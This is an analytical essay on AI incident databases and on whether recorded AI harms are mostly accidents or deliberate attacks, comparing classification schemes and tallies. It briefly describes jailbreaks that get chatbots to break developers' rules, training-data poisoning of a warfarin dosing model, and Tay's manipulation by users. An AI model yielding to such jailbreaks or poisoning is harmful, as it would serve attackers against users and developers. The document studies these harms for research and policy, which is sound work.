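# Accidents and deliberate attacks as sources of near-term AI harm: what incident data show

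## The claim that most AI incidents are accidents, and the records behind it

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused, or nearly caused, harm to people, property or the environment. For example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, a facial recognition system leads police to arrest an innocent person, or a fraudster clones a daughter's voice and phones her mother to demand a ransom. The first two are accidents because nobody intended the harm, even if somebody was careless. The third is an attack, in which a person deliberately uses or subverts an AI system to cause harm. Several public databases now collect such incidents, mostly from the news, and researchers have used them to study whether accidents or attacks are more common.

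Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) made an early count of malicious AI incidents in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. The count takes up one paragraph of the paper, which mostly sets out a framework for judging how risky an AI application is, drawing on theories of why complex systems break down. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a volunteer-edited collection launched the year before, then held 92 incidents. Its website gave no overview of who or what was behind each one, so Williams and Yampolskiy went through them and found 8 with "some degree of malicious intent".

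In three of the eight cases, social media users or creators manipulated an AI system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks: one person fooled a biometric check, and another stole Ethereum cryptocurrency. Another case involved AI-generated video and audio that misrepresented a public official. In the last two, a video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and bots that people had written to edit Wikipedia fought a proxy war of competing edits. Williams and Yampolskiy write that only in these two cases could the AI itself be seen as the malicious agent, and they attribute the apparent malice to goals that set the AI against somebody else. If an attack requires a person who intends harm, the game AI doesn't count, and the Wikipedia bots probably don't either. Excluding both cases lowers the share of attacks from 8.7% (eight of 92) to 6.5%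 (six of 92).

Either way the share is small. They conclude that, "if these examples are representative", most AI incidents happen by accident and fewer than 10% result from malicious intent. That condition matters because the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which labels a much larger version of the same database, now tags about half of the incidents as intentional, a broader term than "malicious".

### How a news story becomes a record

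The AIID's editors work from published sources and record allegations without trying to settle each one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes the procedure, which can be illustrated with a robotaxi that reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Anyone can submit a news story about the event through a form on the site, giving the link and the article's text, author and date. The article is then a "report". An editor searches for an existing record of the event and, if there is none, creates an "incident" with its own number, a cautiously worded title and a description of about 500 characters. Other fields name the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the systems involved. The robotaxi incident is number 1543 in the list in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), published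 in August. If a regulator later opens an inquiry into the obstruction, editors add its notice to the same incident as another report. Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, already had 18 reports in 2020.

To earn a number, an event has to pass five tests:

- There is a specific event, and not just a trend or a worry.
- Somebody can identify an AI system in it.
- The system helped to cause the harm.
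- There was real harm, or a credible near miss.
- At least one source supports the essentials.

For the causal test, Atherton and McGregor suggest asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The system need not be the only or main cause. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its built-in safeguard worked. A paper that demonstrates a theoretical attack on a class of models goes into a separate category called "issues". A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually goes there too. These rules exclude both laboratory demonstrations of attacks and laboratory failures.

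Editors include documented harm by default, "whether accidental, negligent, malicious, or institutionally produced". None of the core fields records intent, and the guide advises editors to leave their own interpretation of it out of the description. Optional labelling schemes can record attacker intent, but Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found that contributors fill these in inconsistently.

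The deployer field is no substitute, because it includes anyone who used the system in the incident, even attackers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares recorded incidents with companies' own risk disclosures, cites an incident for which the AIID lists hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system they exploited. Anyone who wants to know the share of accidents therefore has to judge each recorded case, as Williams and Yampolskiy did, or have a language model do it.

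### The four main collections

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database (AIID) at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. A separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it, with McGregor as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains where the first cases came from. A research assistant, Sam Yoon, began with links that Yampolskiy and another researcher, Catherine Olsson, had compiled. Yoon searched Google for key words from those links, opened the promising results on the first three pages, and left out anything hypothetical, academic or harmless. Yampolskiy therefore helped gather the collection he later helped count. That was not improper, but a collection that starts from two people's links and Google searches is far from a random sample.

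The AI Incident Database (AIID) has grown about seventeenfold since the 2021 count. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and McGregor (2026) put the number of reports at 6,173 in May in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST. Anyone may submit incidents, but a few people contribute most of them. The database's leaderboard lists 902 new incidents under Atherton's name alone, more than half of the collection.

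The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is far larger and more automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and write the summaries. The OECD defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm.

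By the end of October 2026 the OECD listed about 18,712 entries, but many of those are hazards. In April, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some hazards record only statements or meetings. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) included a bank chief's warning about job cuts and a meeting of experts who called for talks between the United States and China, neither of which would get an incident number at the AIID.

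The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. Charlie Pownall founded it, according to beSpacific's *AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies initiative*, and the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* describes it as independent of government and industry. Its entries are selected by hand from public sources and include controversies as well as incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), its definition of an incident covers sudden public events that cause or could cause harm.

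The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AIID and uses a language model to label each incident by risk, cause, severity and other features, including whether the cause was intentional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. In a pilot check, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models' labels with the agreed judgement of two expert reviewers. On the causal labels, which include intent, every model matched that judgement more often than the two reviewers had matched each other before they conferred. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the check covered only ten incidents.

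Because the collections overlap, adding their sizes would count some incidents more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* merged the duplicates, dropped the OECD entries in which no harm had occurred, and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. AIAAIC must therefore hold well over a thousand events that the AIID lacks, and any tally based on the AIID alone covers less than a fifth of the combined total.

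### Why aviation was the model

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a database of AI incidents modeled on safety records in air travel. Airlines and their regulators keep a shared record of failures, experts investigate each case, and designers and operators change their practice accordingly. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this process. AI developers had no such record and, he argued, kept repeating one another's mistakes. A product manager planning a recommendation system for children should be able to learn that YouTube Kids once recommended inappropriate videos (Incident 1 in the database).

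Aviation distinguishes an "accident" from an "incident" by the degree of damage, regardless of intent. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns somebody. When McGregor and others were naming the entries in their first spreadsheet in 2018, they rejected "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" because those words leave out intended harms. McGregor modeled the AIID on both an accident database and CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities that gives each security weakness a common identifier.

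AI incident reporting began without two parts of the aviation system, mandatory reporting and professional investigators. US law requires the aviation industry to report its accidents and incidents, but no such general duty existed for AI when the AI Incident Database (AIID) began, so its contents came with a warning to treat them as a sample of "public incidents". Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) point out in *From Incidents to Insights* that AI incident databases mostly have press coverage in place of investigators, and that this coverage seldom has enough technical detail for a developer to learn how to avoid the same failure. They accept that the AIID has fallen short of its original mission but find it valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to harm.

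Such a collection is also hard to use for comparing accidents with attacks. McGregor built the AIID mainly to show what can go wrong when someone deploys a given system, and one well-documented case is enough for that, however unusual it is. The same records are less suited to estimating what fraction of all incidents are accidents, because missing incidents can skew the estimate.

### From a share of incidents to a priority

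Williams and Yampolskiy stop at the share. It is tempting to go further and conclude that accidents are the larger challenge in the near term, meaning the next few years, with AI systems like those now in use or about to come out. That takes five premises:

1. People can sort AI incidents into accidents and attacks.
2. There are enough recorded incidents to estimate the share of each.
3. The recorded incidents resemble the ones that occur.
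4. The number of incidents of a given kind tracks the amount of harm that kind does.
5. Recent proportions will hold for the next few years.

The "if" clause in the 2021 paper is premise 3. The first two premises are implicit in the counting, and the last two appear nowhere in the paragraph, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to the paper. If the first three premises hold, they establish only that most of the AI incidents that occur are accidents.

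The rest of the argument depends on Premise 4. In September 2026 the OECD listed as a single entry a Taiwanese romance-scam syndicate that used AI voice-changing and deepfakes to defraud more than 20,000 people of over NT$900 million. The AIID also uses a single entry for a delivery robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter.

Premise 5 assumes stability in a technology that has been changing. Only one of the 92 incidents from 2021 was a malicious use of AI-generated video. Deepfake video generation is now the most common primary purpose of the systems involved in incidents, according to the MIT tracker's labels.

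If one of the premises is false, accidents might still be the larger challenge, but the incident counts would no longer be a reason to think so.

If most AI incidents are accidents, developers have reason to spend more on testing and on limiting where their products may operate. If most are attacks, the money is better spent on access controls and monitoring for abuse. Regulators face a similar choice between requiring safe design and acting against people who misuse the products. Governments are also large users of AI, which McGregor gives as a reason for them to collect accident records for their own use. Krawczyk and colleagues, who work at the telecoms company Orange, want incident databases to supply real cases of misuse and system failure for threat intelligence, in which security teams study attackers' methods to recognise the next attempt.

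These groups do not have equal reason to be open. Companies need records of their own accidents to improve their products, but McGregor observes that the same records bear on product liability, which makes collecting them politically awkward. Sharing information about attackers is commercially simpler, and companies already do it. He adds that misuse can also be a security incident, as when a user gets a hosted model to carry out a kind of request its developer has forbidden.

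## What makes an incident an accident or an attack

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a day users had taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack" (Fortune, 2016). It also took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*.

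Some users wanted Tay to produce hate speech and Microsoft did not, so whether the case is an attack or an accident depends on whose intent counts. Researchers have classified it both ways. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) calls it accidental, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* record has the machine-made label "unintentional". *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists it among attacks, and McGregor used it as an example of a security incident in the May 2026 talk at NIST. In his 2021 count with Williams, Yampolskiy treated manipulating a system into hate speech as malicious, though he had classified Tay as accidental in 2019.

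Sorting incidents into accidents and attacks, as premise 1 requires, means deciding whose intent matters and whether expecting a harm is the same as intending it. Four published definitions differ on these questions.

### Whose intent counts

Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard, divide machine learning failures into intentional and unintentional ones, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers shared terms for them. An intentional failure requires "an active adversary" who tries to subvert the system, for instance to make it misclassify something, to extract private training data or to steal the model. An unintentional failure happens without an adversary, when the system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe", perhaps because it earned its reward in a way its designers didn't intend, or because nobody tested it under realistic conditions.

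In seven of the eleven kinds of attack that Siva Kumar and colleagues list, the attacker violates no access rule in the usual technical sense. Users of the chatbot Tay, for example, corrupted the data it learned from just by tweeting at it. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite a laboratory study in which researchers added malicious samples to the training data of a model that doses the blood thinner warfarin. When 8% of the data was poisoned, the model's dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

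However, the scheme covers only system failures, and much deliberate harm involves no failure. When a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to demand a ransom, the cloning software works as designed. Leaving such cases out is reasonable in a guide for people defending their own models, but an incident count based on these definitions would miss many scams and deepfakes.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, based its intent labels for the AI Incident Database on whether a system acted as its operators expected. McGregor (2021) announced CSET's labelling scheme in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* in July 2021, and the database's *CSETv0* page defines the three labels for intent. Annotators choose "deliberate or expected" if the system very likely acted more or less as expected by at least one of the parties with operational control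 over it. They choose "accident" if the harm very likely arose because the system acted unexpectedly, and "unclear" if the evidence is thin or contradictory.

This scheme can classify two people who both intend harm differently. A thief who fools a bank's face-recognition check makes the system do something the bank did not expect, and the bank controls the system, so the theft fits the definition of an accident. A fraudster who runs voice-cloning software controls it and gets the result he expects, so his scam counts as deliberate. The scheme's wording is better suited to finding malfunctions. Arnold and Toner's *AI Accidents* (2021), a CSET brief from the same month, discusses the harm malfunctions could cause.

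The MIT causal taxonomy began as a way to sort descriptions of AI risks, not incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, a harm is "intentional" if a source presents it as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if the outcome was unexpected. A separate field gives the main cause as human, AI or other, but neither field records whose goal it was. Either label therefore fits Tay's hate speech, which was an expected outcome of the users' goal but not of Microsoft's.

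The two fields also give an odd result when combined. Of 988 incidents with MIT labels, 416 are labeled intentional, but only 281 have a human as the main cause and eight have "other". At least 127 must therefore be labeled as both intentional and mainly caused by an AI. Few of those can be cases where an AI agent decided by itself to do harm. More likely, the language model that assigns the labels marked the AI as the cause when a person had used it on purpose.

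### Six ways an AI system comes to do harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a later CSET study, Hoffmann (2025) avoids much of this confusion by asking which party intended the harm. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then tested them on a random sample of 200. Three are intentional and three are unintentional.

Harm by design occurs when a developer builds a system to do harm, and its users generally share that aim. "Nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, are a common example. Hoffmann also includes AI for military targeting, some of which is lawful, so not every harm in this category is a wrong that somebody should have prevented.

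In misuse, only the user or operator intends harm. In 2023, for example, users of the forum 4chan used a voice generator that the company ElevenLabs had built for other purposes to make celebrities appear to say hateful and violent things.

An attack on an AI system exploits a weakness in it. Most of the attacks with real-world effects that Hoffmann describes are "jailbreaks", in which users word their requests so that a chatbot breaks its developer's rules. Soon after ChatGPT came out, people used jailbreaks to get violent content and instructions for crimes. A jailbreak is often the first step in misusing a model, so one incident can involve both an attack and misuse.

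The most common of the six is AI failure, in which the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results. For example, Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. The algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and produced wrong figures for more than 19% of beneficiaries. People complained for some time, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

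Sometimes a person who is supposed to catch such errors doesn't, which Hoffmann calls a failure of human oversight. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sat English tests on behalf of visa applicants. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, and despite the implausibly high rate they rejected more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled the visas of the people whose tests were rejected and began deporting them. Hoffmann suspects that the reviewers trusted the software too much and used its result as their starting point.

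That leaves integration harm, in which the system does what its owner wants, nobody attacks or misuses it, and people suffer from a side effect. Starbucks used software that matched workers' shifts to the number of customers it predicted. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. Hoffmann classes the harm as unintentional because Starbucks is unlikely to have adopted the software to cause hardship.

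The Starbucks case is hard to classify. Under the MIT wording, erratic hours could be an expected outcome of pursuing lower labour costs, which would make the harm intentional. Scott and Yampolskiy call the same software's effects negligent. The facts fit all three labels, and the choice among them depends on whether a company intends a harm that it could easily have predicted but did not seek.

### Five hard cases

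The table below applies the four definitions to five cases. Italicized labels come from the schemes' authors or the incident records, and the others follow from the definitions.

| Case | Siva Kumar and colleagues | CSET, 2021 | MIT | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users goad a chatbot into hate speech (Tay) | *Intentional* | Accident | *Unintentional* | Attack on an AI system |
| An app makes fake nudes | Not covered | Deliberate or expected | Intentional | *Harm by design* |
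| A marketplace rigs its ranking for its own brands (Naver) | Not covered | Deliberate or expected | *Intentional* | *Harm by design* |
| A car crashes on driver assistance while the driver is inattentive | Unintentional | Accident | Unintentional | *AI failure or failure of human oversight* |
| A company leaves a known defect in place (Uber) | Unintentional | Depends on what "expected" covers | *Unintentional* | AI failure and failure of human oversight |

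The nudify app is the clearest case of deliberate harm. All but one of the schemes class it as intentional, and the exception has no category for it. Responsibility is harder to establish, because outsiders often cannot tell whether someone built a model to make sexual images or misused a general one. Hoffmann could not choose between harm by design and misuse in 48 of her 200 sampled incidents. That matters for anyone deciding whether to pursue developers or users, but it does not affect the intentional total, which includes both. The MIT scheme's category "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" also covers humiliating or sexual imagery, so its total is not a count of financial crime alone.

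Intent is disputed in the case of Naver, a South Korean internet company. In October 2020 the country's competition regulator fined it 26.7 billion won, about $23 million, for manipulating shopping and video search in favour of its own services, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 191* records. A Korean paper for the OECD states that Naver did this secretly. Naver denied any plan to exclude competitors. According to Lee, in *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*, the company said it had revised the search logic only to give users the best results.

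Even if the regulator is right, "attack" is a poor word for what Naver did, because the company ran its own product for its own gain, at its rivals' expense. The MIT labels classify the incident as intentional and human-caused, but place it under "competitive dynamics" rather than malicious actors. Counting every "intentional" incident as an attack therefore groups antitrust cases with deepfake scams. Access controls and abuse monitoring may stop a scammer, but they do nothing about a company that sets its own rankings.

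All four definitions class the driver-assistance crash as unintentional, but they leave open how far the manufacturer is to blame. The US road safety agency NHTSA has found that drivers come to trust such systems too much and stop paying attention, partly because of how manufacturers design them. Hoffmann reports that in many of the crashes NHTSA investigated, the car handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Scott and Yampolskiy label a Tesla crash of this general kind accidental, by which they mean that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. That is hard to accept for the whole class of crashes, because people are known to be bad at watching a machine that seldom requires them to intervene.

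The case involving a known defect happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and its safety driver was reportedly streaming a television show. US investigators' documents showed that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, according to *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to* (Beene and Levin, 2019). The AI Incident Database's record of the death, *Incident 4*, attributes it to the AI and labels it unintentional, under "lack of capability or robustness".

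Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) write in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the self-driving car that hit Herzberg had detected her in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Nobody wanted to hit a pedestrian, so "unintentional" is correct, but the label leaves out the deliberate decision to run the car without a safeguard.

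The 2021 CSET definition does not clearly classify this case. The emergency brake did not work, as the engineers expected, but they did not expect the car to kill someone. The system "acted as expected" if the phrase refers to the disabled brake, but not if it refers to the collision.

### Negligence and incentives

One way to handle the Uber case is to add more grades of intent. Scott and Yampolskiy use four:

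- An accidental failure is one that nobody foresaw or could reasonably have foreseen.
- A negligent failure is one that nobody foresaw but somebody could, and perhaps should, have foreseen.
- An intentional failure is one that somebody caused deliberately but without malice.
- A malicious failure is one that somebody started in order to do damage.

Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this departs from engineering usage. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines an accident as an undesired and unplanned event that causes a certain level of loss. It need not be unexpected, so car crashes count as accidents even though everyone knows they will happen. Scott and Yampolskiy wanted to separate foreseeable accidents from the rest, and they class the Uber crash as negligent.

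Their scale still has no grade for recklessness, the legal term for knowingly taking a risk without intending the harm. If Uber's engineers knew that switching off the brake made a collision more likely and accepted the risk, they foresaw the danger, so the failure was not negligent by this definition, but nobody caused the death deliberately either. Many American criminal codes place recklessness between negligence and knowingly causing harm. The gap matters because a company that ships a product with a known defect usually falls into it. Scott and Yampolskiy also concede that their assignments of agency are partly subjective, and adding grades makes that problem worse because annotators can disagree about each new boundary.

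Zwetsloot and Dafoe raise a deeper objection, which a scale of blame cannot answer. Sorting harms into misuse and accidents directs attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused a system or a system misbehaved. The obvious remedies are then to stop that person or make the engineer more careful. In many situations, they argue, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Another engineer at Uber, facing the same competitors and chief executive, might also have switched off the brake. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

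They call this a structural perspective and add it to the other two. In the Uber case, it leads to regulation and legal liability, which change the incentives for every company at once. It also covers harms that involve no accident or misuse. For example, AI that makes it easier to track missiles and submarines could lead a government to fear for its nuclear deterrent and strike early in a crisis, even if no AI were used in the war itself. An incident database would probably never record such harm as an AI incident, because the causal chain is too long. Incident data can therefore provide some evidence about accidents with structural causes, but almost none about harms that result only from changed incentives.

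The AI researcher David Krueger wants people to stop dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse without caveats. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is mainly about existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, but its argument also applies to smaller harms. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because they keep the benefits while others bear much of the risk. He argues that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the outcome, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

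Several AI safety researchers disagreed with Krueger in the comments on his post. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes made the same point about Three Mile Island, where the official commission had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter sided with Krueger, noting that road safety specialists are abandoning the word because it sounds like an excuse. This part of the dispute is about the word's connotations, and explicitly defining "accident" to include negligence resolves it. Krueger granted that Shah had a good point but worried that people who blame developers for accidents may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that discourage care.

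Byrnes and Rob Bensinger also defended the distinction. Byrnes said he needs words to distinguish an AI killing everyone because the people who switched it on wanted that from an AI killing everyone against their wishes. He said newcomers often assume he means the first, even after he has told them repeatedly that he means the second. Bensinger drew the line at whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If a would-be dictator lost control of his own AI, Bensinger would count the result as an accident, because what the dictator wanted made no difference to what happened.

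Krueger asked in reply whether "intend" means that people sought the outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. The MIT taxonomy is ambiguous on the same point. Krueger thought a known side effect is not an accident. Byrnes wanted to use "accident" for any outcome the designers didn't want, however reckless they had been. Krueger later said he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed that these two categories fit existential risk poorly. He gave the example of a war in which both sides' AI systems follow orders and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems did what their designers intended, but he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse.

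Byrnes and Bensinger have the stronger argument on the narrow point that incidents differ in whether anybody was trying to cause the harm. This difference affects what would have prevented them. A fraudster blocked by one tool will look for another, while a company whose car has killed someone usually wants to fix the car. People can sort many incidents this way without settling who was to blame. Krueger, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe, are right about what this sorting leaves out. If accidents include all unintended harm, they include the harm from Uber's disabled brake and Arkansas's uninspected algorithm. Finding that most incidents are accidents then gives no reason to think that most were unforeseeable, or that better engineering alone would have prevented them.

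### When the intent is unknown

Even a precise definition can be hard to apply to a news story. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum from harm nobody could have foreseen, through negligence and reckless disregard, to plainly deliberate harm. Cases in the middle are hard to classify with certainty as harm by design or integration harm, because outsiders seldom know how developers and deployers made their decisions. She therefore treats borderline cases as unintentional "unless there is evidence to the contrary".

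This is a fair presumption when the alternative is to accuse a named company of deliberate harm, but it raises the unintentional total and lowers the intentional one. Hoffmann does not report how many cases the rule decided, so the size of this effect is unknown. The 2021 CSET scheme avoided the problem by letting annotators answer "unclear", which they did for 24 of 100 incidents. A presumption like Hoffmann's could have classified many of those as accidents. The MIT definition tends to raise the intentional total instead, because it counts a harm as intentional even if it was only expected.

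The presumption affects some culprits more than others. A scammer's purpose is obvious from the ransom call, but a company's may be visible only in internal records. The allegation against Naver came from a competition regulator's case, and investigators released more than 400 pages on the Uber crash about 20 months after it happened. Without such an inquiry, a rigged ranking might look like an ordinary side effect of a search algorithm, and an annotator following the rule would call it unintentional. Most of the deliberate harm that the rule hides is therefore probably done by companies and public agencies through their own systems. The rule hides far fewer attacks by outsiders, so it distorts a comparison of accidents with attacks less than a comparison of unintentional with intentional harm.

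## What the tallies show, and why they disagree

Estimates of the intentional share of recorded AI incidents range from 4% to about half. Researchers counted in different years and defined "intentional" differently, and some used a language model to label the incidents. Differences in how many scams each collection contains are not the main reason for the gap, because most of the counts draw on the same source, the AI Incident Database (AIID).

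Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of AIID incidents by human readers in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, to compare programmers' worries about AI with actual failures. Two of them read all 874 incidents in the AIID on 13 January 2025 and gave each one or more labels. They found malicious use in 242 incidents and an unreliable AI system in 440.

Other counts cover narrower sets. *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) examines 240 incidents that threatened safety or security, most of them from the AIAAIC repository. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. TechRound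 reports results from the news site Cybernews, which sorted only the AIID's incidents from 2025.

| Count | Incidents | Who labelled them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021 | 92, the whole AIID at the time | The two authors | 8 with malicious intent (9%) |
| CSET's 2021 labels, on the AI Incident Database site | 100 from the AIID | Two annotators per incident | 72 accident, 24 unclear, 4 deliberate or expected (4%) |
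| May and colleagues | 240 on safety and security, 2014–2023 | One author | 179 misbehaviour by the AI, 61 misuse (25%) |
| Gao and colleagues | 874, the whole AIID in January 2025 | Two authors | 440 unreliable AI (50%), 242 malicious use (28%); labels can overlap |
| MIT labels, on the AI Incident Database site | 988 from the AIID | A language model | 560 unintentional, 416 intentional (42%), 12 other; 283 under malicious actors (29%) |
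| Li and colleagues | 499 on generative AI | Two authors | 198 malicious use (40%) |
| Hoffmann | Random 200 from the AIID | The author | 89 AI failures (45%); 48 either misuse or harm by design (24%); most incidents unintentional |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, late 2026 | 1,600, the whole AIID | A language model | About half intentional |
| Cybernews, via TechRound | 346 from 2025 | Cybernews staff | 179 deepfakes (52%), 132 frauds (38%) |
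| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 involving children | Two team members | 779 deployment and governance failures, 297 misuse (22%), of which 228 malicious (17%), 196 technical failures, 59 privacy failures |

### How 4% became half

CSET's 4% and Williams and Yampolskiy's 9% probably differ because CSET's definition leaves out people who trick somebody else's system. Both figures date from 2021, so the period covered probably does not explain the difference. CSET's share would rise to 28% if all 24 "unclear" incidents were deliberate, so the true share could be much higher than 4%.

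Time made a bigger difference. Gao and colleagues counted an incident as malicious use if someone deliberately used AI to generate harmful content or steal training data, which is close to what Williams and Yampolskiy were looking for. By January 2025 the share of malicious incidents had tripled to 28%. If both teams would have judged the first 92 incidents alike, about 30% of the incidents added since then were malicious.

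A language model, used in place of human readers, put 283 of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, or 29%, in the category for malicious actors and misuse. That is about one percentage point from the figure Gao and colleagues got by reading 874 incidents, and the two sets probably overlap heavily.

The share of attacks depends considerably on the choice of label. The same model marked 416 of the same 988 incidents, or 42%, as intentional. At least 133 of these don't fall under malicious actors, including Naver's rigged search ranking. The 133 may include some attacks on AI systems, because the MIT scheme lists security weaknesses under a separate heading. But the category containing that heading, privacy and security, has only 76 incidents. Even if all 76 were attacks, the total would reach only 36%, so 42% overstates the share of attacks.

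When the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* covered roughly 1,220 incidents, the model had marked 51% as intentional and put 35% under malicious actors. Newer incidents explain much of that increase, since 57% of those from 2025 fell under malicious actors. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, and about half are still marked as intentional.

Hoffmann's sample gives only a range for the intentional share. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether the mechanism was misuse or harm by design, both of which are intentional. She was sure of the intentional mechanism in some others, but most incidents came from unintentional ones. Her intentional share is therefore between 24% and 50%, compared with 51% for the MIT model on the same database at around the same time. Borderline cases probably account for part of the gap, because Hoffmann's presumption lowers the intentional total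 and the MIT definition raises it.

### How reliable the machine labels are

The best-known figure, about half, depends entirely on a language model's judgement. The MIT AI Risk Repository states that the model's judgements match an expert consensus about as often as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence is not yet published. The published pilot check covered ten incidents. The TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) described the approach as not yet fully validated.

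A test of a similar tool gives some idea of what to expect from the MIT labels. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, co-written by Simon Mylius, who produced those labels, a language model searched the AIID for incidents that matched a precise description. It agreed with human assessors about as well as they agreed with one another. However, the test used only two descriptions, and Mylius and his co-authors call it a sanity check with negligible statistical significance.

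*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports a larger test on a different question, whether an incident involved people relying too much on AI. A researcher labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each flagged 37 incidents, but only 26 of these were the same. They agreed on 78 of the 100, which gives a kappa of 0.53. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

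The same thing could be happening with intent. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the close match between Gao and colleagues and the MIT model is good evidence about the overall share but weaker evidence about any single incident. Anyone who filters the tracker for a narrower group, such as intentional incidents with severe physical harm, should read the matching cases before relying on the number.

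Human labels are also imperfect. After two practice rounds, agreement between Gao and colleagues' two readers reached a kappa of 0.71. Jiao and colleagues' coders reached 0.67 for causes of harm on a related measure, where 0.67 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Those coders found the distinction between improper and malicious use, which matters most here, among the hardest to make.

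The tracker's labels may also have changed over time. Between the 988-incident set and the one with about 1,220, the number of intentional incidents rose from 416 to around 620. If the old labels had stayed the same, nearly nine in ten of the extra incidents would have to be intentional, which seems unlikely given that 57% of 2025 incidents involved malicious actors. The share of incidents that the model rates as high-risk under the EU's AI law has also fallen, from 35% to 26%. That works out to about 425 incidents before and 415 now, even though the database has grown by almost a third.

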